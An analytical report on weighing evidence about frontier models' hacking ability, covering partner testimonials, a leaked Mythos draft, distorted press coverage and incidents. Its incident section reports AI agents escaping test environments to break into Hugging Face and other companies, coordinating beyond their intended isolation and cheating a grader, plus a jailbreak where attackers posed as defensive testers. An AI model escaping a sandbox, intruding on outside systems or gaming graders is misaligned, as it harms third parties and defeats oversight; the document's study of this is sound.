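Cloudflare (2026), which provides security and delivery services for websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward". The company highlighted the model's ability to combine several minor bugs into a working exploit. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

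Cloudflare's account is fairly direct evidence that the model finds flaws in real systems. It is less direct evidence about thresholds that require exploits, because the 2,000 findings are bugs rather than exploits, and Cloudflare gave the model source code that an outside attacker would usually lack. Anthropic invited Cloudflare, but Cloudflare wrote its own account, so it is a moderately independent source. Outsiders can't check the count because the code is private. "Step forward" is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, since Cloudflare acknowledged that a clean comparison with earlier models was difficult.

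Cisco later repeated Cloudflare's figures in a post about its own scan of 1.8 billion lines of code. Anthropic had written that Cloudflare's team "considers" the false-positive rate better than human testers', but Cisco stated this as fact. The 2,000 bugs mentioned in both companies' posts are still only one observation, made by Cloudflare. Cisco's own scan used several frontier models, so its results are hard to credit to any one of them.

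The chief technology officer of SpecterOps gave a more striking report about GPT-5.6-Cyber. He said the model had finished "in under a day" a job that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He didn't describe the job or name the earlier models. He also praised the reduction in unnecessary refusals, which may explain some of the improvement, since the earlier models may have refused parts of the job that they were able to do. In OpenAI's test of requests for advanced techniques such as exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical, its top threshold, so a model can receive praise this strong without reaching that threshold.

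### Measured comparisons

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a customer's systems. Anthropic invited XBOW to assess Mythos Preview about two months before XBOW published its results on 12 May. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten of the company's experts tested the model. XBOW built its main benchmark from open-source web applications with known flaws, frozen at the vulnerable version. The model could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if XBOW's system confirmed a working way to exploit the flaw.

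Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models had the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. The practical importance of the 42% reduction depends on how often Opus 4.6 succeeded. If Opus 4.6 had found half the flaws, Mythos Preview would have found 71%. If Opus 4.6 had found 90%, Mythos Preview would have found only about 94%.

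XBOW's test is more direct than Cloudflare's count because it required a working attack. However, the targets were web applications with known flaws, and descriptions of those flaws might have been in Mythos Preview's training data. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, which XBOW didn't test. XBOW designed the test itself, although it needed Anthropic's invitation and wrote that it could "finally" share its findings. Outsiders can examine the method but can't rerun XBOW's internal benchmark.

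Ziegler's less favourable results make the report more credible. In a test of judging whether a script was safe to run against a live site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, as curl's maintainers found too. At equal estimated cost, it was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks, and Ziegler thought running GPT-5.5 for longer was often the better choice. Cost matters to a buyer, but it doesn't affect whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

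Ziegler found that removing access to the live site reduced the model's performance more than removing the source code, even though every flaw was visible in the code. He then pointed out that XBOW's product provides safe access to live sites. The finding may well be correct, but because it favors XBOW's product, it needs independent confirmation more than the other findings do.

Tenable published the most restrained account. Eleven of its experts spent more than 500 hours and 40 billion tokens on Mythos Preview over a month. They found that the model worked well with expert direction and purpose-built tools, but produced noisy results when it ran on its own. The number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs of the same prompt on the same target. Only a fraction of the findings were real exposures, and none belonged to a new class of flaw. One analyst's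 use cost $41,700 in a month.

Tenable's findings may be compatible with Cloudflare's praise for the low rate of false positives, because the two companies may have counted different things. Tenable discounted a real bug if attackers couldn't reach it or if existing defences already dealt with it. Cloudflare may have counted a report as false only if there was no bug. Neither result establishes how often the model can build a working exploit.

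A partner can have as much commercial interest in a modest verdict as in an enthusiastic one. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning and tools for prioritising flaws, concluded that traditional scanners remain essential and that the hard part is now deciding which flaws matter. It also sells a service that uses OpenAI's models. Its figures on variance are more useful than its general conclusion. However, it didn't publish the number of findings or the share that were real, and it compared Mythos Preview with conventional scanners, not with another AI model.

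### Why agreement among partners counts for less

A developer that chooses both its partners and which of their statements to quote can make partners appear to agree even if most are unimpressed. Suppose it wants four enthusiastic quotations from 50 partners. Suppose also that each partner independently has a 60% chance of being enthusiastic if the model has crossed the threshold and a 10% chance if it hasn't. The developer will almost certainly find four enthusiastic partners if the model has crossed the threshold, but it will still find them about 75% of the time if the model hasn't.

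The likelihood ratio for all four quotations together is therefore about 1.3 (1 divided by 0.75), which would raise a reader's probability from 20% to 25%. If the reader had picked four partners at random and all were enthusiastic, each quotation would have a ratio of 6. Together, the four would have a ratio of 1,296 and raise the probability from 20% to 99.7%.

Anthropic's use of XBOW's report is an example of selective quotation. Ten days after XBOW published the report, Anthropic quoted two phrases from it, "significant step up over all existing models" and "absolutely unprecedented precision". Both quotations were accurate, and Anthropic noted that the second referred to performance per token, but it left out XBOW's reservations about judgement and cost. SecurityWeek's summary was fairer because it included the mixed results on judgement.

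Statements about the whole group of partners are harder to cherry-pick. Anthropic wrote that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, which could not be true if only a few enthusiasts had good results. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's count, and the company did not say who assigned the severity ratings. When reviewers checked a set of serious ratings from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, they confirmed fewer than two-thirds.

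Partners can also share a bias that no method of sampling them would remove. Security companies gain customers when people are worried about hacking. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* lists a headline in which Palo Alto Networks' chief executive said that Mythos had boosted demand. Most partners also use the models to find flaws in code they control. Fifty such partners could all be right about that work and still know little about whether the model can break into a defended network from outside.

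### Why partners are still worth hearing

Partners know their own systems better than any evaluator does. They can test a model on code that has never been public, so contamination is much less of a problem than in XBOW's benchmark or ExploitBench. An experienced security team can also tell an important flaw from a technicality, a difference that a bug count doesn't show.

Partners also have something to lose. Cloudflare sells security, so admitting to 400 serious bugs in its most important systems is partly against its interest, even if it also advertises its diligence. A security firm that exaggerated would look foolish once its competitors got the same model.

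Partners' actions can be more informative than their statements. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Because patches take engineers' time to write and customers can count them, the increase is good evidence that the company took the findings seriously. It doesn't show which model found the flaws or whether that model could have exploited them.

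### What a useful partner statement contains

A partner's statement needs the same details as any other test report, such as the model version, the task, the number of attempts and any human help. It should also name the comparison model and the terms of access. For instance, XBOW's work began before Glasswing launched, so XBOW may not have tested the stronger version of Mythos Preview that partners later received. Tenable's 30% variance shows why a single run isn't enough. The access tier can affect the result more than the model's skill does. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% even with Daybreak Blue access, so a Blue user who reports that Sol "couldn't" write an exploit might be describing a refusal.

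| What a reader needs | XBOW | Tenable | SpecterOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mythos Preview, no build given | Mythos Preview, no build given | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Task | Exploit known flaws in web applications | Several kinds of security work, targets not named | Vulnerability research, not described |
| Attempts | Up to 80 actions per case | Over 500 hours in total | Not given |
| Human help | XBOW's agents ran the benchmark; experts ran other tests | Experts directed the model and checked its findings | Not given |
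| Comparison | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | Conventional scanning tools | Earlier models, not named |
| Terms of access | Invited by Anthropic | Research only, no use in products | Early access as an OpenAI partner |

A partner could cover all six points in a short paragraph, such as this invented one: "We gave the May build of the model the source code of our current router software and asked it to take over a router with every protection turned on. It succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts without help from our engineers, while Opus 4.6 failed all 20. The developer gave us free credits and read this statement before we published it."

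## Leaked drafts and the reporting built on them

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos where anyone could read it. The company launched Mythos Preview twelve days later. A few early customers already had the model but had published nothing about it, so until the launch the public had little information beyond the draft and the articles about it.

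### What the leak established

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quoted at length from the draft, which was among close to 3,000 unpublished files connected to Anthropic's website. Nolan's companion article, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), explains that Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and that anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch files without logging in. Many of the files were leftover banners and logos, but they also included a PDF about a retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

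Two outside researchers, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge and Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, separately found and reviewed the documents. Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess the material. Both could judge where the files came from and what they contained, but Nolan doesn't report that either had used the model.

Fortune then contacted Anthropic, which closed the store, blamed "human error" and confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers. A spokesperson called the model "a step change" with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". After that, nobody had good reason to doubt that the draft was authentic or the model real.

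The draft's most alarming claims had much less support. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Neither of Nolan's articles contains a test result that supports these claims. Anthropic's spokesperson didn't repeat them, and "meaningful advances" is a much weaker phrase than "far ahead". Security companies' shares still fell after the leak.

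It was also unclear whether Anthropic would ever endorse the text. The company described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". It had an obvious interest in playing them down, and Nolan noted that the draft already had headings and a publication date, as a page ready for launch would. But The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) supports Anthropic's description. Two versions of the post had apparently surfaced online, identical except for the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The subtitle of the Capybara version still used the name Claude Mythos. Anthropic may still have been deciding what to call the model, and so may not have settled on its claims about hacking.

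A leaked launch post is still advertising. The leak was an accident, so Anthropic didn't choose the timing, but its staff wrote the text to present a product. In April, Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Fortune (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his complaint would apply to the draft as much as to the launch.

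### The draft compared with what followed

Anthropic's April launch, and the tests that came after it, make it possible to check the draft claim by claim.

| Claim in the draft | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name is Claude Mythos, or Capybara | Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos kept, Capybara dropped from the launch name |
| It belongs to a new tier, larger and more intelligent than Opus | Amazon's launch notice described a new class of model | New class confirmed, size unverified |
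| It scores "dramatically higher" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity | Published scores showed large gains in all three | Confirmed, mainly by Anthropic's own tests |
| It is far ahead of every other AI model in cyber capabilities | Anthropic's launch message compared it with human experts; outside tests found a lead over other models | Changed, then partly supported |
| Models like it will outpace defenders | Rivals released comparable models within months | Wave confirmed, effect on defenders unverified |
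| Organisations will get early access so that they can secure their code | Anthropic launched Project Glasswing | Confirmed |
| It is very expensive to run and to use | Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | High price confirmed, running cost unverified |
| Anthropic will make it much more efficient before any general release | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted because of its hacking ability, and released a safeguarded successor in June | Changed |

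The new tier was an easy claim to confirm, because a company can create a product tier by announcing one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) used the phrase "fundamentally new model class", but Amazon sells access to the model and had no reason to question the label. A larger model would explain both the new class and the high price, but so would other things. The website claudefa.st still lists Capybara as the model's internal tier, but it may only be repeating the leak.

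The claim about scores has better evidence. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model beat Opus 4.6 by at least ten points on three programming benchmarks and a mathematics olympiad. On CyberGym, which requires a model to reproduce a crash, it scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so it failed about half as often. Its lead was far larger in Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

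DataNorth seems to have misread the result of that experiment. It reports that the model can turn 72.4% of "identified vulnerabilities" into working exploits. The model's 181 successes would be exactly 72.4% of 250 attempts. If the figure comes from there, it is the success rate for repeated attempts on known flaws in a test program, but DataNorth's sentence implies that the model can exploit nearly three-quarters of the flaws it finds in any software.

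The claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model is the one most relevant to a capability threshold, but Anthropic made a different claim in its launch message. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model finds flaws "better than all but the most skilled humans", a sentence that doesn't mention other AI models. Later outside work supported a narrower version of the draft's claim. AISI and Epoch AI both found Mythos Preview ahead of earlier models. The word "currently" in the draft was important, though, because GPT-5.5 soon roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

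It is still unclear whether the prediction about defenders is correct. Well-staffed defenders such as Mozilla seem able to keep up, but most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November had no known patch.

The draft was right about the first step in giving access to the model but less reliable about the next. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported a release to a handful of large technology firms so that they could first test the model against their own products. That is close to the draft's plan of giving defenders a head start. According to The Decoder, the draft also described gradually expanding access through Anthropic's programming interface, and a wider release once the model was cheaper to run. The change Anthropic had made by the time of the wider release in June was to add a set of safeguards.

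The draft predicted the direction of the later evidence well, but it contained no figures for estimating the size of any result. Fortune and The Decoder quoted no passage that mentions a formal threshold.

### Whether to trust the next leak

The Mythos draft is a single case of a leaked draft that turned out to be broadly right. If a reader starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next leaked draft is broadly right at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), after *s* successes in *n* cases. That chance is 50% with no cases and 2/3, or about 67%, after one success in one case.

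The eight rows of the table aren't eight independent tests, because all the claims came from one document at one company. A writer who knew the launch plan would get the name, the price and the early-access programme right together. People also remember leaks that came true and rarely check leaked drafts about cancelled products, so 67% is probably too high for leaks in general.

The calculation also assumes that the next leak will resemble this one, which came from the company's own server, close to a launch, and which the company confirmed within hours. Nolan lists similar accidents at other firms, including one in 2018, when a file on Apple's website exposed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Such leaks tend to be reliable about names, dates and plans because the company decides those itself. An authentic draft can still be wrong about how the company's model compares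 with a rival's, because the company doesn't decide that.

A leaked test report would be much stronger evidence than a leaked launch post. Engineers write test reports for colleagues who need to know what went wrong, and outsiders can check the scores, settings and failures in them. An anonymous screenshot that the company won't discuss is much weaker evidence. Forgery becomes easier after a real leak, because a forger can build a convincing fake around the quotations already in the press. The Decoder sensibly checked its copies of the Mythos draft against what Fortune had published, but a careful forgery would pass the same check.

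### What different kinds of reporter can establish

Nolan saw the draft, had an outside expert assess the files and put the findings to Anthropic before publishing. This is about as strong as reporting on a draft's contents can be, and that part of the article would deserve a 1 on the NATO scale, for confirmed information. The draft's claim that the model was far ahead in hacking would have deserved a 6 that same evening, because nobody outside the company could yet assess it. It is therefore a mistake to repeat everything in the article with the same confidence.

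When a source is anonymous, the reader has to rely on the reporter's judgement of who the source is and what they could have known. In June 2026, several outlets reported that Mythos had found flaws in classified American government systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, attributed this to "a US official" and made clear that the flaws were found in a test, not an outside break-in. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* added that it was unclear whether anyone could immediately exploit them. Both caveats limit what the story shows about a threshold that requires working exploits. Because the systems are classified, no outsider can check the result or find out how well defended the systems were.

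Such a story can be distorted when it is retold. In a Russian version, *Mythos разнёс защиту АНБ изнутри*, Antipov (2026) claimed in the headline that Mythos had smashed the National Security Agency's defences from inside, and that frightened intelligence services had demanded an end to access for the whole world. The summary described a secret experiment that got out of control. None of this fits the official's account of a planned test.

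Sometimes the company briefs a reporter openly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI gave Axios the news about Astra first. The original story, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own post and rests on the same evaluations, so the two are one piece of evidence about the model. Axios also reported, citing an unnamed White House official, that OpenAI had told the administration about its plan to delay the release. That supports the claim that OpenAI took the matter seriously, but the official did not independently assess what Astra can do.

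Technical reporters can go further by examining the material themselves. The Decoder did this on a small scale when it compared the two versions of the Mythos draft and found something Fortune hadn't reported. Anyone with both texts can check that finding, but it is about the document. To learn about the model, a reporter would have to rerun a test or find somebody who has.

A rewrite of another outlet's story adds no evidence about the model. It may bring an accurate account to more readers and explain the matter better than the original, but it may also introduce errors that later writers copy.

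### Several articles, one source

Most coverage of the Mythos leak goes back to the two Fortune articles that Nolan published two minutes apart, so it offers less independent confirmation than it appeared to. Quartz based its account on Fortune's. Noqta's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Mythos, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet* (2026) names Fortune as its source in the last line. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Security Lapse Exposes Unreleased AI Model Details* links to Fortune for further reading. OODA Loop's *Leak reveals Anthropic’s ‘Mythos,’ a powerful AI model* credits Fortune with the first report but summarises someone else's article about the leak, so its readers were at least two steps away from Nolan. The Decoder's first short report also relied on Fortune, though The Decoder later added its own comparison.

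Counting these five outlets as five confirmations would be the same mistake as multiplying the odds once for every article about a leaked draft.

If an article credits its source, tracing it is easy. Otherwise, readers can usually identify the source from the quotations. If every quotation already appears in an earlier article, and the later one contains no new document, interview or test, it probably has no source of its own. Shared mistakes are even better evidence of copying, since two reporters working separately would seldom make the same odd error.

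The copies also differ from the original in small ways. Nolan wrote that Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess the files and that Paz and Pauwels had located them separately. Quartz wrote that both researchers were working at Fortune's request. OODA Loop wrote that independent researchers had found the exposed store first, while Quartz credited Nolan with finding it. These details affect how independent the two researchers seem. The Decoder's first report and Noqta's summary also changed Nolan's "assets", many of them discarded images, to "nearly 3,000 internal documents", which makes the leak sound far more revealing than it was.

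Noqta made a much worse error by writing that Anthropic had classified Mythos as "high capability" for cybersecurity under "Anthropic's own Preparedness Framework". The Preparedness Framework belongs to OpenAI, and Anthropic had made no such classification. The phrase almost certainly comes from a passage about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in Nolan's article. A reader who trusted Noqta would have believed that Anthropic had formally placed Mythos above a cyber threshold, a claim that needs a primary document.

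Nolan's article may have made the mistake easier. It said that the latest models from both companies had "crossed a threshold that the companies say poses new cybersecurity risks", which doesn't distinguish OpenAI's formal level from Anthropic's general warnings. It also said that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, when OpenAI had only treated it as High. Even a very good report on a leak can be imprecise about thresholds, particularly in background paragraphs that summarise older news.

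In a headline on 27 March, Fortune stated as fact that a new model "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks", departing from its own reporting within a day. In the text of its follow-up, Fortune (2026) still wrote that the company "believes" the model poses such risks.

### How coverage of Astra lost the words "cannot rule out"

Many reports of OpenAI's announcement on 7 August 2026 made clear that the company had only said it could not rule out a Critical designation for Astra. Axios put "cannot rule out" at the start of its first sentence. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) included the word "possible" in its headline, although "risk" isn't quite the same as capability. SiliconANGLE wrote that Astra "may qualify" for the designation. Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted a news report, *OpenAI tightens controls on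 its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), that also used "could not rule out". Lieu was promoting a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, so a political interest in a story doesn't always lead to exaggeration.

Other outlets reported the statement as a finding, often only in the headline. The iClarified headline *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) contradicts the article's summary, which has the correct wording. Noqta's *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model After Detecting Critical Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes "cannot rule out" in its first sentence, then states that a model had for the first time "triggered this classification". In *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, Park (2026) wrote that evaluations had found Astra "crossed into" Critical, but kept OpenAI's phrase further down. In a later article, Park wrote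 that the evaluations indicated Astra "had reached" the threshold.

Someone who read only the headlines of these articles would be misled, though reading the articles themselves could correct the mistake. Axios may have contributed by calling OpenAI's statement a "designation", which a hurried writer could easily take to mean that OpenAI had assigned Astra a rating.

Later reports also exaggerated the pause. OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Noqta wrote that it had "halted development work", and Park later wrote that it was "shelving a multi-billion dollar asset". Exaggerating the pause makes the evidence that Astra was dangerous seem stronger than it is. OpenAI did pause some of its largest training runs that summer, including some for Astra, but this was after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve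 Astra.

Software can also introduce errors. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the concern to "internal and external assessments". OpenAI had mentioned internal evaluations and "expert assessments", but had not said that the experts came from outside. The entry therefore implies an independent check that OpenAI had not claimed. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view, but people quoting the entry can easily leave out both warnings.

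An article's metadata can also contain mistakes that its readers won't see. The headline of Chen (2026), *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*, is accurate, but the page's description for search engines and social media names Meta as the company that slowed Astra down. A program that collects such descriptions would attribute OpenAI's model to Meta.

OpenAI's September finding made the August headlines look right in hindsight. An outlet that drops the words "cannot rule out" will sometimes be right by luck, but its readers can't tell when.

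Dates can also be wrong. One AI-assisted research note dated OpenAI's announcement to 10 August, three days late. The date may have come from Chen's article or the report on Lieu's website, both published that day. The error makes the articles by Axios, iClarified and others from 7 and 8 August seem to come before OpenAI's statement, so a reader could mistake coverage of the announcement for independent reporting that the company later confirmed.

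## Incidents and other indirect signs

Break-ins, delayed launches and falling share prices can be indirect evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they are not designed to measure a model. The reader has to infer the model's ability from the event, and that inference can be weak even when the event is beyond doubt.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

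The incident is unusually well documented. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose model had attacked it, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had no reason to promote OpenAI's models, although an unprecedented attacker does make a victim look less careless. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part five days later, and the security firm CrowdStrike, an OpenAI partner, helped to check its account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They studied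 how the agents behaved and reasoned, so their report is better evidence that the models acted on their own than that Hugging Face was hard to break into.

The technical report attributes the main attack to a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, for instance by repeating an exploit that other agents had already worked out. Early readers could easily have overestimated Sol's role, because OpenAI's first post named it and described the prototype only as "even more capable". OpenAI had rated Sol High, so a model that its developer rates below Critical can still take part in a serious break-in.

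People gave the agents almost no help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says "no human directed" their actions, though staff had set the original task, reduced the safeguards and allowed very large amounts of computing. The agents also shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. A threshold that excludes human help doesn't exclude this cooperation, but the incident is better evidence of what many copies did together than of what one copy could do alone.

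How well Hugging Face had defended itself is harder to judge. OpenAI's technical report says the agents attacked "hardened production environments". The agents used several zero-days, so patching promptly would not have kept them out, and a live platform presumably has its normal defences on. But they also had working credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. The attack ran over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face tightened the controls on its clusters and improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests serious alerts had not always reached someone that quickly before.

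In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar accepts that the incident proves models can carry out a whole intrusion. He adds that the techniques were familiar, the attack was loud and existing detection caught it. His employer, Sophos, sells security products, so it benefits if people believe that established defences still work. But Hugging Face's own account supports his claim that the attack was loud. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. A network that lets an attacker fail thousands of times is an easier target than one whose defenders respond to the first alarm.

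OpenAI's research systems were not a much better test. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop. On 19 July, agents took full control of one machine through a publicly known flaw, which means the machine lacked current patches.

OpenAI's second condition for Critical requires a model to carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The break-in fits the "start to finish" and "broad goal" parts better than OpenAI's laboratory attack on a browser does, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is still unclear whether the strategy was "novel" and the target "hardened".

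The same incident can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first claim is that a model can break into some real company without human help. A report of such a break-in might appear 30% of the time if the claim were true, and 1% of the time if it were false, because investigators had mistaken a person's work for the model's. The likelihood ratio is 30, which would raise a reader's probability for the claim from 20% to 88%. Suppose the second claim is that the model can do this to hardened targets. A model slightly below that level could still break into many ordinary companies, so the report might appear 20% of the time even if the claim were false. If it would still appear 30% of the time were the claim true, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability rises only from 20% to 27%. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging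 Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* argues that open-source models are sufficient for such attacks. If that is right, the second ratio is even closer to 1.

None of this can support the claim about Astra. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". According to the technical report, a different unreleased model from Astra's family regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model had different post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour), and it relied on keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The incident is at most a hint about Astra, and the outside investigators covered events only up to 13 July. Showing that Astra can do whatever the prototype did would require comparing the two models on hacking tasks, because a newer model isn't necessarily better at them.

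The incident also casts doubt on some test results. OpenAI found that its internal grader for ExploitGym didn't check whether a model had used the intended flaw, and most of the agents involved had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Scores from those runs may be too high. Astra's later score on the same benchmark is more trustworthy if OpenAI had fixed the grader by then.

### Models that left Irregular's tests

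OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, and Anthropic added a fourth case in September. Meta announced a case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's cases became public on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). All of these cases happened in tests that Irregular, the outside evaluator, had built or run.

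| Developer | Who documented it | Model | Target's defences | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four cases | Anthropic; METR agreed to investigate | An early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | In the first three reported, basic techniques were enough, such as using weak passwords | None during the runs |
| Meta, one case | Meta, in a short statement, and Irregular | Not named by Meta; Muse Spark 1.1 according to The Information's sources | Not known | None reported |
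| Google, three websites | The press, then Google and Irregular | "Gemini", with no version given | Guessed or publicly exposed passwords were enough | None reported |

A model that gets in through a weak password has shown that it can find and use one. This doesn't establish whether it could also enter a hardened system, the kind of target the strictest thresholds are about. Strong defences might have stopped it, but it might also have been capable of a harder attack than the one it used.

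Anthropic's cases are better evidence of persistence. Single copies of Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours without a person stepping in, which is relevant to thresholds that describe long attacks. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. These figures don't show how often Claude would succeed, because in most of the other runs the model had probably never tried.

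The type of victim can also make an intrusion look harder than it was. Mythos 5 entered a security company's systems through an automated scanner that routinely installs unknown software to check it for malware, and Claude didn't know the company existed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the activity, which could mean that Claude was quiet or that nobody was watching closely.

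Irregular said that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sophisticated cyber action". But Irregular had an interest in playing the incident down, because Meta blamed it on the firm's misconfiguration. Meta's own statement, which Huo (2026) called "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, does little to settle the matter. Without the model's name or any description of the target, the case is of almost no help in judging a claim about a particular model.

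The run of disclosures between July and September looked like a sudden jump in ability across the industry because companies only started looking for incidents in July. The earliest Anthropic case dates from January, and Google's from May. Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories in late July, but Google's cases stayed out of the news for about seven more weeks, so a developer's silence is poor evidence that its models have done nothing similar.

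In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, after a longer study, it concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The new explanation matters a great deal for judging whether Claude is safe to use, but it doesn't change how hard the targets were to break into.

Anthropic was probably not boasting when it said Claude had hacked three companies, since a company advertising its model's hacking skill would be unlikely to stress that the model found no complex flaws. Some analysts did wonder whether it was boasting, and Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased its message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3" in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

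### The espionage campaign of 2025

In these cases nobody meant to attack the victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the company's own Threat Intelligence team, describes the best-known deliberate attack. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to carry out attacks by passing them off as defensive testing. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

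Treating that percentage as evidence that the model crossed a threshold assumes that the human share was unimportant. The people who choose targets and decide when to go further may supply most of the judgement while doing a tenth of the work. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought Anthropic had played down the human role. Even by Anthropic's own figures, the campaign doesn't meet a threshold that requires the model to act without human help.

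The campaign is more relevant to thresholds about uplift, but there is no measure of how the attackers would have done without Claude. A state-backed group could presumably have attacked the same organisations anyway, perhaps more slowly. Because the attackers were experienced hackers, the campaign also provides little evidence of how much Claude would help a beginner.

Outsiders could check much less than in the Hugging Face case, where the victim published its own account. CyberScoop quoted the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the report had no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let others recognise an attack, and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without such indicators, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same campaign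 had hit them. Outsiders also can't tell how well the targets were defended. Accounts of the campaign tend to say only "Claude", so it can't be used as evidence for or against any particular version.

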